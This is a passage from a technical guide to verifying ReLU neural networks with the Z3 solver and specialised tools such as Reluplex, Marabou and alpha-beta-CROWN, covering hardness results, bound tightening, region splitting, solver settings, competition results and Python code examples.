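In Soltanalian's model, an adversary chooses a network with weights and biases between −1 and 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, then changes each of them independently. He proves that no sound and complete verifier can run in polynomial time on average on the noisy versions of every such network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly, which few researchers believe.

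The proof uses puzzles with a wide gap between the two possible answers. Even if a puzzle is guaranteed either to have a solution or to leave at least a tenth of its clauses false under every choice, telling the two cases apart is NP-hard. Soltanalian turns a puzzle with m clauses into a network with four ReLUs per clause. Its largest output is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that must be false:

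```
solvable puzzle              largest output = m/3
every choice fails ≥ m/10    largest output ≤ 0.3m
threshold                    19m/60, which is m/60 from both
```

Noise changes about 14 numbers per clause, so its total effect also grows with m. On average, it changes the output by at most about 0.009m, roughly half of the margin m/60 ≈ 0.017m. The chance that noise flips the answer is at most e^(−m/8), so a fast verifier for the noisy networks would almost always solve the original puzzles.

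Soltanalian also remarks that a similar argument works for a network that adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the connections of a graph, using one copy of the example network per connection. For inputs between 0 and 1, its largest output is the largest number of connections that one can cut by dividing the graph's points into two groups. This number is 2 for a triangle, and finding it for any graph is another NP-hard problem.

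The theorem concerns worst-case networks, and Soltanalian notes that it does not predict how long verification takes for trained networks. It also does not rule out fast methods when the number of inputs or unstable neurons is limited.

### What makes a query hard

The number of unstable neurons matters more than the total number, because the solver doesn't have to try both cases for a neuron that stays active or inactive throughout the region. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports that, on a benchmark with four inputs and up to 500 unstable ReLUs, the mixed-integer problems became too large to solve within the time limit as the number of unstable ReLUs grew.

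Larger regions make more neurons unstable. Katz and colleagues proved local robustness with Reluplex around the same ACAS Xu input for five region sizes:

| δ | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

A region ten times as wide took about 2,400 times as long.

More inputs allow more activation patterns for the same number of neurons. With one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, Zhang and colleagues had to check 65 patterns in a system with two inputs and 5,695 in another with three. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives theoretical bounds that also grow with the number of inputs. For a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and a description N bits long, known algorithms can decide whether the output is ever positive in about N^((ℓ−1)d) time. With three layers and five inputs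 the exponent is 10, so doubling N multiplies the bound by about a thousand. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3SAT, any algorithm's exponent must grow with the square of ℓ + d.

Under that bound, more layers are always worse, but experiments have not consistently shown this. Kuper, Katz and colleagues found in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than those with a few wide ones. Guidotti and colleagues found no clear pattern. Their network with layers of 16 and 8 neurons was easier than the one with a single layer of 32. However, none of the four solvers could handle the network with layers of 32 and 16, while two of them handled a single layer of 64.

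Dense weights slow down each simplex step and lead to longer learned clauses. Sparse networks can still be hard to check, because the networks in Soltanalian's proof have at most three inputs per neuron.

Z3 can return `sat` after finding one violating input, but it must rule out every activation pattern to return `unsat`. Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared two networks, one with 300 hidden neurons and one with two hidden layers of 60. Z3 took 1.1 seconds to show that their outputs sometimes differ, but could not decide within ten minutes whether the outputs stay close or whether the networks always choose the same class. Some `sat` queries are also hard, including all eight ACAS Xu queries and the three Fourier queries that timed out.

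Size alone is a poor guide to whether Z3 can check a network. Z3 took 24 minutes to prove the two identical networks equal, though each had 4,000 ReLUs and 5.6 million parameters. The two copies perform the same calculations, so Z3 can probably match them neuron by neuron without trying activation patterns.

### Measuring your own limit

Published timings come from other networks, properties and versions of Z3, so they are a poor guide to how a particular project will fare. The experiment by Guidotti and colleagues is a good template: train the same kind of network at several sizes, vary the region, and find where the answers stop. The code below measures one such query:

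```python
import time
from z3 import set_param

def run(layers, x):
    for W, b in layers[:-1]:
        x = np.maximum(x @ W.T + b, 0)
    W, b = layers[-1]
    return x @ W.T + b

def count_unstable(layers, centre, eps, n=10000):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
    h = rng.uniform(centre - eps, centre + eps, (n, len(centre)))
    count = 0
    for W, b in layers[:-1]:
        z = h @ W.T + b
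        count += int(((z >= 0).any(axis=0) & (z < 0).any(axis=0)).sum())
        h = np.maximum(z, 0)
    return count

def measure(layers, centre, eps, delta, minutes=10, seed=0):
    set_param('smt.random_seed', seed)
    x = [Real(f'x{k + 1}') for k in range(len(centre))]
    s = Solver()
    s.set('timeout', minutes * 60000)
    y = encode(layers, x, s)
    s.add([And(v >= exact(c - eps), v <= exact(c + eps))
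           for v, c in zip(x, centre)])
    s.add(Or([Or(v <= exact(t - delta), v >= exact(t + delta))
              for v, t in zip(y, run(layers, centre))]))
    start = time.perf_counter()
    reply = s.check()
    seconds = time.perf_counter() - start
    return reply, seconds, count_unstable(layers, centre, eps)
```

`measure` checks whether any output can move by δ or more when each input moves by at most ε. `count_unstable` runs the network on 10,000 random inputs from the region and counts the neurons that are active for some and inactive for others. It can miss a neuron that changes state only in a small part of the region, so the true number may be higher.

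1. Train networks of about five sizes on the real data, starting with one small enough for Z3 to settle easily. Networks with random weights can behave differently.
2. Choose about ten inputs from the test data as centres, and several values of ε up to the one the application needs.
3. For each combination, use one δ for which the property should hold and one for which it should fail. Keep the `sat` and `unsat` times separate, since averaging them hides the slow proofs.
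4. Repeat each query with three or more seeds. The seed changes Z3's guesses, and the time can change a lot with them.
5. Count an `unknown` as "longer than the limit" and leave it out of any average.

The practical limit is the largest network and region for which Z3 finishes nearly all the `unsat` queries. Small steps in ε are worth the extra runs because the solving time can jump from under a second to more than an hour, as it did for the motor networks, and a trend fitted to the easy queries would miss the jump. Plotting the time against the number of unstable neurons often shows the trend more clearly than plotting it against network size.

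When a query times out, it also helps to export it with `to_smt2()` and try a second solver. If cvc5 or Yices2 solves it in seconds, the timeout was due to Z3 rather than the difficulty of the problem.

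## Making a query easier for Z3

When Z3 times out, the first changes to try are those that preserve the formula's meaning, because any answer to the easier query also answers the original one. If these fail, weakening the formula or changing the network may help, but this limits what an answer proves.

### Bounds and stable neurons

A ReLU needs a case split only if its weighted sum z can be both positive and negative within the region. Interval arithmetic identifies many ReLUs that don't need one. It computes a lower bound on z by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the sum smaller, and an upper bound in the opposite way. The resulting output ranges become the input ranges for the next layer.

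If a ReLU h = max(0, z) has input bounds l ≤ z ≤ u over the input region, it can be replaced with h = z when l ≥ 0 and with h = 0 when u ≤ 0. Both replacements are exact inside the region, so `sat` and `unsat` keep their meaning. For example, the second network for the distance between x1 and x2 computes y′ = 2·max(0, x1 − x2) − max(0, x1) + max(0, x2). On the unit square, x1 and x2 are never negative, so max(0, x1) and max(0, x2) can be replaced with x1 and x2, and only max(0, x1 − x2) still needs a case split.

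In the example network, both sums range from −1 to 1, so both neurons are unstable. Intervals give only the earlier bound y ≤ 2, not y ≤ 1.

### The triangle relaxation

For an unstable neuron, the graph of the ReLU lies on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Three linear conditions therefore hold for every real input:

```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
```

They confine the point (z, h) to a triangle. (Big-M with separate bounds allows the same triangle when its 0-or-1 variable can be a fraction.) In the example network, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, which gives:

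```
h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2
h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2
```

Adding the two lines cancels the inputs and leaves h1 + h2 ≤ 1. This proves the property without a case split.

The function below computes the intervals, replaces stable neurons and adds a triangle for each unstable one:

```python
from math import ceil, floor

def frac(f):
    return RealVal(str(f))

def encode_bounded(layers, x, low, high, solver, name='n'):
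    solver.add([And(v >= frac(p), v <= frac(q))
                for v, p, q in zip(x, low, high)])
    h, lo, hi, unstable = list(x), low, high, []
    for i, (W, b) in enumerate(layers, start=1):
        new, bounds = [], []
        for j in range(len(b)):
            w = [Fraction(float(k)) for k in W[j]]
            c = Fraction(float(b[j]))
            l = c + sum(k * (p if k > 0 else q) for k, p, q in zip(w, lo, hi))
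            u = c + sum(k * (q if k > 0 else p) for k, p, q in zip(w, lo, hi))
            l = Fraction(floor(l * 1000), 1000)     # round outwards
            u = Fraction(ceil(u * 1000), 1000)
            z = weighted_sum(W[j], h, b[j])
            v = Real(f'{name}_{i}_{j + 1}')
            if i == len(layers) or l >= 0:          # output, or always active
                solver.add(v == z)
            elif u <= 0:                            # always inactive
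                solver.add(v == 0)
                l = u = Fraction(0)
            else:                                   # unstable: triangle only
                solver.add(v >= 0, v >= z,
                           v <= frac(u / (u - l)) * (z - frac(l)))
                unstable.append((v, z))
                l = Fraction(0)
            new.append(v)
            bounds.append((l, u))
        h = new
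        lo, hi = zip(*bounds)
    return h, unstable, hi

x = Reals('x1 x2')
s = Solver()
y, unstable, top = encode_bounded(layers, x, [0, 0], [1, 1], s)
print(top[0])                 # 2, from the intervals
s.push()
s.add(y[0] > 1)
print(s.check())              # unsat, from the triangles
s.pop()
```

The limits in `low` and `high` should be integers or fractions. Rounding l down and u up avoids some long fractions and keeps the triangle valid, because the triangle for a wider range contains the one for a narrower range. The bounds hold only inside the box, so a query about a larger region needs a new encoding.

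A `sat` from the triangles alone may be false. To get the full network back, one adds the exact ReLUs as well:

```python
s.add([v == relu(z) for v, z in unstable])
```

The exact conditions imply the triangles, so the triangles are then redundant and both answers are valid again. The triangles still help because simplex can use them before the search engine guesses anything. The earlier query about ten copies of the example network took at least 1,024 contradictions. It now needs no guesses, because the triangles limit each output to 1 from the start.

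Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, tested these redundant conditions on 500 robustness queries about a small network that predicts vehicle collisions. Yices and the mixed-integer solver Gurobi were too slow to be practical until the formulas included the relaxation. Ehlers left Z3 out of the comparison because it was much slower than Yices, but Z3 may well benefit too, since it computes in exact fractions as Yices does.

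The relaxation also covers max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values. The output is at least each value, and at most the sum of the values minus the sum of all their lower bounds except the largest bound.

### Tighter bounds

The triangles get smaller as l and u get closer together, so better bounds improve the whole formula. Suppose the example network had a second-layer neuron max(0, 1.5 − h1 − h2). Interval bounds put h1 + h2 between 0 and 2, so 1.5 − h1 − h2 could be as low as −0.5 and the neuron looks unstable. Maximising h1 + h2 subject to the triangle constraints gives 1, so 1.5 − h1 − h2 is at least 0.5 and the neuron is always active.

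Ehlers minimises and maximises every neuron's value in this way, rebuilds the triangles from the new bounds, and repeats until the bounds stop changing much. He also adds the negated property to the constraints, which tightens the bounds further. The resulting bounds hold only for inputs that violate the property, so they can't be reused for a different property.

Each of these steps is a linear program, which a floating-point solver handles much faster than Z3. However, a bound that is wrong by a rounding error could exclude a real counterexample and make Z3's `unsat` result wrong. Ehlers uses a fixed safety margin of 0.0001. A safer method is to have Z3 confirm each bound by checking that z > u and z < l are each `unsat`.

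Triangles constrain each neuron separately, so they allow h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0 when x1 = x2, although h1 − h2 always equals x1 − x2. Conditions that involve several neurons can rule out such combinations but take much more computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three selected neurons at a time. The specialised verifier Marabou solved 301 of 344 robustness queries with these conditions and 202 without them. Computing them for nearly all neurons took so long that Marabou solved only 94. Most of the gain came from networks with Leaky ReLUs, which scale negative values down instead of setting them to 0. On a network that mixed ReLUs with sign and max functions, Marabou solved 18 of 36 queries with or without the selected conditions.

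### Splitting the region

Shrinking the input box narrows every range. In the example network it eventually makes both ReLUs stable, at the same moment, because their sums are x1 − x2 and its negative:

| Input box | Range of x1 − x2 | Interval bound | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 0 to 1, x2 from 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | y ≤ 2 | 2 |
| x1 from 0.25 to 1, x2 from 0 to 0.75 | −0.5 to 1 | y ≤ 1.5 | 2 |
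| x1 from 0.5 to 1, x2 from 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | y ≤ 1 | 0 |

In the last box, the network is the single linear expression y = x1 − x2, and intervals alone prove y ≤ 1.

A proof for a small box covers only that box, but proofs for several boxes can together cover the whole region. Cutting the unit square into quarters gives two boxes like the one in the last row and two that each contain half of the diagonal. In the diagonal boxes, x1 − x2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so h1 and h2 are each at most 0.5, and again y ≤ 1. Four interval calculations therefore prove the property for the whole square.

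The property holds if Z3 returns `unsat` for every box, and fails if it returns `sat` for any box. If Z3 returns `unknown` for some boxes and `unsat` for the rest, the property remains undecided, but the proofs for the `unsat` boxes are still valid. The boxes should share their edges, because conditions such as x1 < 0.5 and x1 > 0.5 would leave out the points where x1 = 0.5.

The parts don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time. Each process has to build its own formula:

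```python
from itertools import product
from multiprocessing import Pool

def check_box(box):
    low, high = zip(*box)
    x, s = Reals('x1 x2'), Solver()
    s.set('timeout', 60000)
    y, unstable, _ = encode_bounded(layers, x, low, high, s)
    s.add([v == relu(z) for v, z in unstable])
    s.add(y[0] > 1)
    return str(s.check())

halves = [(Fraction(0), Fraction(1, 2)), (Fraction(1, 2), Fraction(1))]
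if __name__ == '__main__':
    with Pool() as pool:
        print(pool.map(check_box, product(halves, repeat=2)))   # four 'unsat'
```

Halving every input range gives 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but 2^784 for one with 784 pixels. It is better to split only the regions that Z3 can't solve in a set time. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) first try the whole region for five seconds. If time runs out, they halve the widest input range and allow each half 1.5 times as long, then do the same to any half that times out. For networks with many inputs, one can split on a neuron instead, with z ≥ 0 in one query and z ≤ 0 in the other.

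Fairify, the fairness checker, provides the best evidence that this works for Z3 itself. Splitting the region and removing inactive neurons raised the number of networks Z3 settled from one to 19, though it found a counterexample in all 19 cases.

#### Symmetry and narrower questions

Symmetry can reduce the region Z3 has to search. Swapping x1 and x2 doesn't change the example network's output, so any violation of y ≤ 1 is still a violation after the swap, and we can add the constraint x1 ≥ x2 without missing one. Both ReLUs are stable under this constraint. Bjørner and colleagues report that such constraints tend to have a dramatic effect on symmetric problems, and that Z3 has no tactic that finds symmetries in arithmetic by itself.

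Queries that compare two inputs of one network are often symmetric, even though trained networks rarely are. For global robustness, the violation |y − y′| ≥ ε can be simplified to y − y′ ≥ ε, because swapping x and x′ flips the sign of y − y′.

A more realistic region can also help, though the proof then covers fewer inputs. Ehlers tried to prove that no small change would turn a particular handwritten 3 into a 4. His verifier proved this in under two minutes when each pixel could change by up to 8%, but timed out after four hours at 12%. He then replaced the limit on each pixel with a requirement that changes to neighbouring pixels differ by at most 5%, to imitate stains on paper. That proof took nine minutes, although many pixels could change a lot.

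### Exact ReLUs for some neurons only

Some proofs need the exact behaviour of only a few neurons. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a solver that starts with triangle relaxations for all unstable neurons and makes neurons exact as needed.

The first neuron of the example network never outputs more than x1, but the triangle relaxation isn't enough to prove this. At x1 = x2 = 0 it allows h1 = 0.5, while the real network gives h1 = 0, so the solver's value for this neuron is wrong. Once h1 is encoded exactly, Z3 proves the property with h2 still relaxed.

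```python
from z3 import is_true

def check_gradually(solver, unstable):
    while (reply := solver.check()) == sat:
        m = solver.model()
        wrong = [(v, z) for v, z in unstable
                 if not is_true(m.eval(v == relu(z), model_completion=True))]
        if not wrong:
            break
        solver.add([v == relu(z) for v, z in wrong])
    return reply

s = Solver()
y, unstable, _ = encode_bounded(layers, x, [0, 0], [1, 1], s)
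s.add(Real('n_1_1') > x[0])
print(check_gradually(s, unstable))      # unsat
```

An `unsat` at any stage proves the property for the full network, because every real run of the network also satisfies the relaxed conditions. A `sat` counts only if the real network violates the property on the input that Z3 returned. That is guaranteed when every neuron's value is correct, but it can also happen when some are wrong, so it is worth running the network on that input in every round.

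Each round makes at least one more neuron exact, so if Z3 answers every query, the loop ends after at most as many rounds as there are unstable neurons. Gokavarapu reports no experiments, so the benefit is unknown. In the worst case, the loop still ends with the full formula, and the earlier queries only add time.

### Reusing work between queries

Searching for the largest safe δ, or for an explanation of a decision, takes many similar queries about one network. `push` and `pop` avoid rebuilding the formula, but `pop` discards the clauses that Z3 has learned since the matching `push`, since they may depend on conditions that no longer apply. Assumptions keep them. Each optional condition gets a true/false switch, and `check` receives the switches that should be on:

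```python
from z3 import Bool, Implies
s = Solver()
y = encode(layers, x, s)
s.add(square)
over_half, over_one = Bool('over_half'), Bool('over_one')
s.add(Implies(over_half, y[0] > Q(1, 2)),
      Implies(over_one, y[0] > 1))
print(s.check(over_half))                # sat
print(s.check(over_half, over_one))      # unsat
```

A learned clause that depends on a switch includes the switch's negation, so it has no effect when the switch is off. The second query turns on `over_half` too, even though y > 1 already implies its constraint, so that clauses learned in the first query apply immediately.

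Learned clauses can be carried over safely only from a looser query to a stricter one. Elsaleh and colleagues prove that if a combination of active and inactive neurons is impossible for one query, it stays impossible for any stricter query, meaning one that has a smaller input region or requires a stronger violation. In the trace of the example network, Z3 learned from y > 1 that the first neuron can't be active while the second is inactive. That clause doesn't hold for the looser query y > 0.9, because the input x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 produces that pattern.

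Elsaleh and colleagues added this kind of reuse to Marabou. The average time to search for the largest safe change to an image of a digit fell from 316 seconds to 234, and the search succeeded for 185 of 1,000 images instead of 160. For 491 queries that needed region splitting, the average time fell from 84 seconds to 44. Explanations of image classifications hardly got shorter. Nobody has reported the same measurements for Z3.

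Reusing a Z3 solver can slow down its queries. Bjørner and colleagues explain that after the first `push` or `check`, Z3 switches to an incremental mode that skips its usual preprocessing. The skipped steps include `solve-eqs`, which uses equations to eliminate variables, and `elim-uncnstr`, which removes variables that occur only once. These two steps can make a large difference. The function `find_violation` calls `push`, so every query it makes runs without them. For a single hard query, a fresh `Solver` with all the conditions added before the first `check` may be much faster.

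### Solver settings and tactics

A tactic is a step that rewrites or solves a formula, and Z3 has more than 100 of them. Z3Py can chain several into a solver:

```python
from z3 import Then
t = Then('simplify', 'propagate-values', 'solve-eqs',
         'elim-uncnstr', 'smt').solver()
y = encode(layers, x, t)
t.add(square + [y[0] > 1])
print(t.check())              # unsat
```

This solver preprocesses the formula at every `check`, and it starts from scratch each time. Bjørner and colleagues classify tactics by how the new formula relates to the old one, which determines the answers that carry over:

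| New formula | `unsat` carries over | `sat` carries over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| equivalent | yes | yes | `simplify` |
| satisfiable exactly when the old one is | yes | yes, after Z3 restores the missing values | `solve-eqs` |
| weaker | yes | no | `sat`, which ignores the arithmetic |
| stronger | no | yes | `nla2bv`, which allows only a limited set of numbers |

No published guide covers which tactics suit ReLU networks. Bjørner and colleagues call the choice an "experimental craft" that users should practise on small instances. In the one clear success they describe, a custom chain of tactics was about ten times as fast as Z3's standard one on some of the larger queries from Alive2, a tool that checks compiler optimisations. They also warn that some tactics ignore time and memory limits.

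The tactic `blast-term-ite` is a bad choice for networks because it turns `a + If(c, b, d)` into `If(c, a + b, a + d)`, which copies the rest of the sum into both branches. A weighted sum of 50 ReLUs could grow to 2⁵⁰ branches.

The old arithmetic solver, selected with `set_param('smt.arith.solver', 2)`, is also easy to test. So is Z3's parallel mode, but the developers' draft contains only an unexplained remark that it gives no speed-up. Running separate boxes or seeds in different processes is more predictable. None of these choices changes the formula's meaning, so they can be compared on speed alone.

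### Changing the network

If the query is still too hard, the only option may be to simplify the network. Removing a neuron that is provably inactive throughout the region doesn't change the outputs there. Removing any other neuron creates a different network, which may satisfy a bound that the original violates. Without its second neuron, the example network computes max(0, x1 − x2). If x1 is at most 0.9, this smaller network satisfies y ≤ 0.9, but the original outputs 1 at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1.

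Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Setting many weights to 0 shortens the sums, and penalizing neurons whose bounds l and u have opposite signs makes more neurons stable. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) found that sparse weights alone made some intractable queries solvable, and that adding the stability penalty then made verification 4 to 13 times as fast. They used a mixed-integer verifier, but Z3 also benefits from having fewer unstable neurons.

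Both methods can reduce accuracy, and so can a smaller architecture. Ehlers simplified a standard digit classifier because computing a single bound for the original took more than 30 minutes. The simplified network had 18 ReLUs and classified 95.05% of the test images correctly.

A proof about a pruned, retrained or simplified network covers only that network. To rely on the proof, the developer has to either deploy that network or prove that it agrees closely enough with the original, using a query that contains the ReLUs of both.

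## Specialised verifiers and the limits that remain

If a query is still too hard for Z3 after these changes, the next step is a verifier that handles only neural networks. Such verifiers work with the ReLU directly, and most compute in floating point, often on graphics processors. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks were too hard for Z3 in 2017, but three of these specialised verifiers now decide every standard property of those networks in under two minutes each.

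### Reluplex and Marabou

Z3's simplex solver receives no constraints from a neuron's ReLU until the search engine has chosen whether to treat the neuron as active or inactive. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, avoids most of these choices. It gives each neuron two variables, b for the weighted sum and f for the output. Ordinary simplex lets a variable violate its bounds until a later step corrects it. Reluplex also lets f differ temporarily from max(0, b), then repairs the pair by setting f to max(0, b) or b to f.

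Their worked example has one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

```
b1 = x,   b2 = −x,   y = f1 + f2
```

The text describes the output as always equal to the input, but these equations, which are the example network with x2 fixed at 0, compute |x|. The query is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. The error doesn't affect the answer because |x| = x in that range.

| Step | x | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | Still wrong |
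|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y, and f1 with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f1 should be max(0, b1) = 0 |
| Raise b1 to f1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b1 should equal x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b2 should equal −x |
| Lower b2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

Reluplex returns `sat` with x = 0.5, and it never had to guess whether either neuron was active.

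Repairs can undo each other, so the program counts how many times it has repaired each neuron. After five repairs to the same neuron, it splits the search into two branches, one with b ≥ 0 and one with b ≤ 0. Katz and colleagues chose the limit of five by experiment. Having a limit guarantees that the search ends.

Reluplex computes in floating point. Every 5,000 pivots it puts the current values back into the original equations and adds up the errors. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds the tableau from the original one. Most runs needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues note that these checks raise confidence in an answer but do not guarantee soundness. Z3 computes with exact fractions, so its answers are sound unless a bug affects them.

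Marabou is the successor to Reluplex and also accepts piecewise-linear functions other than ReLU, such as max and sign. It came second in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, in 2023 and third in 2024, but does not appear in the results for 2025 or 2026.

### Bound propagation on graphics processors

Alpha-beta-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, works mostly without a linear solver. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and substitutes these lines backwards from the output to the inputs. The upper lines come from the triangle relaxation, which already proved y ≤ 1 for the example network. Each substitution is a matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can bound many subproblems at once.

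The "alpha" in the name refers to the lower lines. Any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so there is a choice of slope for each neuron. In the example network the lower bound is:

```
y ≥ α1(x1 − x2) + α2(x2 − x1) = (α1 − α2)(x1 − x2)
```

With α1 = 1 and α2 = 0 this only proves y ≥ −1, but with equal slopes it proves y ≥ 0, which is exact. Alpha-beta-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the ascent can stop at any point.

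If the bounds are too loose, the program splits a neuron or an input range, bounds each part, discards the parts it has proved, and splits the rest again. This is called branch and bound. The "beta" terms let the bounds use the conditions that a split adds. Suppose the program has split on the first neuron and is working on the branch where z = x1 − x2 is at least 0. The upper line for the second neuron gives h2 ≤ (1 − z)/2. Over the whole square this can reach 1, but only at z = −1, which is outside the branch. Since z is never negative in the branch, adding βz for any β ≥ 0 keeps the bound valid there:

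```
h2 ≤ (1 − z)/2 + βz        with β = 1/2:   h2 ≤ 1/2
```

One multiplier halves the bound, and no linear solver was necessary. The program finds good values of β by gradient steps too.

### Clause learning with better bounds: NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, has the same overall design as Z3. A search component decides which neurons are active, a second component looks for contradictions, and the search learns a clause from each one, which plain branch and bound does not do. In Z3, the second component is an arithmetic solver that ignores a ReLU until the search has decided it. NeuralSAT's second component also bounds the undecided neurons, so it can find a contradiction after far fewer decisions. Its developers report that it needs no tuning for each type of network.

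### Mixed-integer solvers and small, hard networks

Mixed-integer solvers such as Gurobi work on the big-M encoding. They first solve an easier version that allows fractions in place of 0 and 1, and branch only where that leaves the answer open. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, compared this method with others on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. They checked whether changing each pixel by up to 0.026 could alter the predicted digit. Attacks had already found counterexamples for some images, so at most 90% could be robust.

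| Verifier | Time limit per image | Images proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 10 s | 33% | 7 s |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,000 s | 40% | 1,026 s |
| Marabou 2.0 | 10,000 s | 28% | 6,200 s |
| Mixed-integer, all ReLUs exact | 10,000 s | 40% | 6,100 s |
| nnenum | 10,000 s | 49% | 4,995 s |

Allowing alpha-beta-CROWN 200 times as long settled only 7% more of the images, because the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs that matter, while the number the program can process grows only in proportion to the time. On a different network, with 107,496 ReLUs, alpha-beta-CROWN took two seconds per image and verified every image for which attacks had not already found a counterexample. That network's training had made it easy to verify, but it classified only 29% of images correctly.

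Liao and colleagues' own verifier first runs alpha-beta-CROWN briefly to settle the easy images. It then bounds each neuron in turn with a small mixed-integer problem that encodes only a few ReLUs exactly and keeps the triangle relaxation for the rest. It picks these few by solving one linear program and estimating from the solution how much each triangle loosens the bound. This rule needs about a sixth as many 0/1 variables as an earlier one for the same accuracy. On six hard networks with up to two million parameters, the share of undecided images fell from between 20% and 58% to between 8% and 15%, at an average of 46 to 417 seconds per image. Z3 can also encode only some ReLUs exactly, and these results are the best evidence so far that doing so is worthwhile.

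### The annual competition

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, grew out of a 2019 workshop and has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on machines that cost the same to rent. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores nothing. Each benchmark counts equally towards the total.

Eight teams entered the neural network verification competition in 2025, and one withdrew. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists 16 regular benchmarks, each with votes from at least half the teams, and 9 extended ones. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The 2026 edition had 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition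 (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table covers the regular benchmarks and every tool that finished in 2025, plus one newcomer. The two years used different benchmarks, so the numbers solved are comparable only within a year.

| Verifier | 2025 place | 2025 solved | 2025 wrong | 2026 place | 2026 solved | 2026 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | 2,575 | 0 | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | | | | 2 | 3,108 | 0 |
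| PyRAT | 3 | 2,092 | 0 | 3 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 2,437 | 5 | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,101 | 0 | 5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 1,872 | 2 | 6 | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | 6 | 1,596 | 0 | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 1,439 | 55 | 12 | 559 | 2 |

In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove one of these properties on 41 networks and timed out on four more. Faster hardware accounts for part of the gain, since the 2026 tools ran with a graphics card and 32 virtual processors.

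Wehbe and Bak of Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code, mostly with the Claude Opus 4.8 model, to write the verifier Vibecheck over two months. It combines bound propagation, mixed-integer solving and its own branch and bound.

SobolBox estimates the range of each network output from sample points and local optimisation, then uses Z3 to compare that range with the property rather than to search the network. Sampling can miss the true maximum, so the tool's developer describes its `unsat` answers as unsound.

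The count of "wrong" answers includes both false proofs and violations that a tool reported without a working counterexample. Agate, a newcomer, gave 955 wrong answers in 2026, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. Running the network on each counterexample catches such errors but not false proofs. The SoundnessBench benchmark therefore contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and alpha-beta-CROWN gave its only wrong answer of 2026 on it.

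Rounding also affects the scores. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They rescored the results with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, which accepted more counterexamples and so contradicted more proofs. SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 and NNV's from 0 to 19, while alpha-beta-CROWN still had none. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the property's input limits exactly. If its output falls short of violating the property by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool's proof.

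### Moving a query to ONNX and VNN-LIB

Competition tools read two files. An ONNX file holds the network, and a VNN-LIB file holds the region and the violation. PyTorch can write the ONNX file. The first lines below rebuild the example network in PyTorch, and a network that is already there needs only the export:

```python
import torch
net = torch.nn.Sequential(torch.nn.Linear(2, 2), torch.nn.ReLU(),
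                          torch.nn.Linear(2, 1))
with torch.no_grad():
    for layer, (W, b) in zip([net[0], net[2]], layers):
        layer.weight.copy_(torch.tensor(W))
        layer.bias.copy_(torch.tensor(b))
torch.onnx.export(net, (torch.zeros(1, 2),), 'net.onnx')
```

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB is a small part of the SMT-LIB language that Z3 reads. The inputs are X_0, X_1 and so on, and the outputs are Y_0, Y_1 and so on:

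```python
def write_vnnlib(path, low, high, outputs, violation):
    lines = [f'(declare-const X_{i} Real)' for i in range(len(low))]
    lines += [f'(declare-const Y_{j} Real)' for j in range(outputs)]
    for i, (l, u) in enumerate(zip(low, high)):
        lines += [f'(assert (>= X_{i} {l}))', f'(assert (<= X_{i} {u}))']
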